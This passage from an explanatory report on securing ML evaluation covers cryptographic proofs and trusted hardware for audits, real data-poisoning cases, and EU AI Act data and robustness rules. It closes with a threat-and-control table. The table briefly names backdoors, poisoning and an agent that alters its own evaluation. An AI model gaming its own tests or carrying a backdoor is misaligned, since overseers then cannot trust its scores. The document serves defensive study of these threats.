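| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of sequence model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 4.1 GB |
| Image decoder | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a very small language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds | 219 GB |

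Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of parameters, so a proof for nanoGPT takes about twenty times as long as one for the image decoder, even though the decoder has four times as many parameters. A single machine would need less than nine hours to make proofs for the small convolutional network on 10,000 images, but more than ten months to make them for 10,000 one-token answers from nanoGPT. A company can make the proofs in parallel, but each machine needs enough memory for the proving key. South and colleagues acknowledge that these limits ruled out the most advanced models.

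Secure hardware can handle larger models. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's operator can't read it. The hardware signs a statement identifying the software loaded inside. The model's owner and the auditor check this statement, then send their files encrypted, so neither sees the other's. The software runs the test and releases one overall result. A public log stores a signed record linking this result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data. Users can later check that the model answering their questions has the same hash.

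Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on Amazon's cloud service, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the same model on an ordinary graphics processor. They report that it cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor, but the second figure compares an unprotected ordinary processor with the graphics processor. At their prices, the protected version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the graphics processor $0.12, a factor of about 48. They expect that graphics processors with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about a factor of five, but they did not test any.

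Because memory was limited, Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model by storing its parameters less precisely. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the MMLU knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the graphics processor. Part of the difference came from a change in how much text the model could take in at once. The system can certify that the compressed model came from the full one, and they suggest that a company could then deploy the full model based on the compressed model's audit. The 7.5-point difference is a reason to be cautious about doing so.

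Users must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of secure hardware. Repeating the test on hardware from different manufacturers makes a false result less likely, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the model or the test questions.

Both methods show that a particular model received a particular score on particular data. The score can still be misleading if the labels are wrong, or if the model trained on the test questions or contains a backdoor. A company could also test 27 versions and publish a proof for only the best. If the auditor keeps the questions secret and the public log includes every run, readers can at least count the attempts.

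### What standards and laws require

NIST's taxonomy is voluntary guidance and covers validation only thinly. Its index of attacks has no entry for altering validation data or scoring code. It defines poisoning as an attack during training, and uses "testing data control" to mean changing a deployed model's inputs. It does include the dropout attack by Yuan and colleagues as an example of a supplier adding malicious code. Vassilev and colleagues call protection against such suppliers a critical open problem, partly because the randomness in training makes the code's behaviour harder to verify. They also write that poisoning meant to lower overall performance usually shows up in standard measures such as precision and recall, but this holds only if the validation data and scoring code are intact.

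Poisoning is considered difficult in practice, but there are several real cases. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after less than a day because users' messages had corrupted it. Attackers also sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files. All these systems kept learning from new data after release. Developers of such systems have to repeat their data checks for every update, because a signed list of the data in the first release does not cover data added later.

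The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, defines training, validation and testing data separately. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training and validation data have their usual meanings, and one purpose of validation data is to prevent overfitting. Testing data are used for an "independent evaluation" before the system goes on sale or into use. A validation set can be a separate data set or part of the training set, with a fixed or variable split, so cross-validation qualifies.

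The EU AI Act's data requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires developers to manage training, validation and test sets appropriately, including the data's origin, collection and labelling. The sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 10 does not mention hashes, duplicates shared between sets or how many times developers may use a test set. One of the Act's explanatory recitals, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows developers to use certified outside services to help meet these requirements. Such services verify the integrity of data sets and how developers train, validate and test.

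Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, an article in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, explains that systems must resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change their use, outputs or performance. The Article's list of attacks links data poisoning to the training set. An attack on a validation set taken from the training set might therefore count as poisoning, and an attack on a separate validation set might still fall under the general duty. Neither reading clearly covers a developer who inflates the company's own scores, because the duty concerns unauthorised third parties. The EU's Joint Research Centre (2023) warned, when the Act was still a proposal, that some high-risk systems based on new technologies might be unable to meet its cybersecurity requirement.

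The definitions have applied since February 2025, but Articles 10 and 15 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The hospital's classifier, as a medical device, would probably fall into the second group. Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt until their developers change the design significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for its changes.

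### Matching controls to threats

Many researchers do not keep their data sets properly separate. Kapoor and Narayanan catalogued cases of leakage, and tuning on test data is common. These published failures do not show what share of projects sign their data, audit their labels or lock away a test set. Schnabl and colleagues describe their system as a prototype.

| Threat | Controls that help | What can still get through |
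|---|---|---|
| Altered validation data | Signed hashes, label audits, a classifier that compares the sets, scoring the runners-up on new data | Subtle changes made before signing |
| Poisoned training data or a backdoor | Provenance records, label audits, defences that use a trusted reference set | Triggers nobody tests, or poison in the reference set |
| Sabotaged training code | Code review, verified random numbers, precision and recall for every class | Changes that affect only rare inputs |
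| Leakage between sets | Splitting by patient, hospital or date, near-duplicate searches, preparing each set separately | Unrecognised links between records |
| Test questions in a language model's training data | Secret or newly written questions, contamination tests | Paraphrases and small gains |
| Overfitting through repeated scores | Nested cross-validation, a custodian, submission limits, the Ladder, one final test | Use of several accounts, or of copies outside the custodian's control |
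| Publishing only the best result | A public log of every run, a test plan written in advance | Private tests on similar data |
| An agent that alters its own evaluation | A locked scorer, closed test files, transcript review | Shortcuts that the rules and reviewers miss |
| A false score, or a different model after testing | Cryptographic proofs, secure hardware | Flawed test data, or flaws in the hardware |
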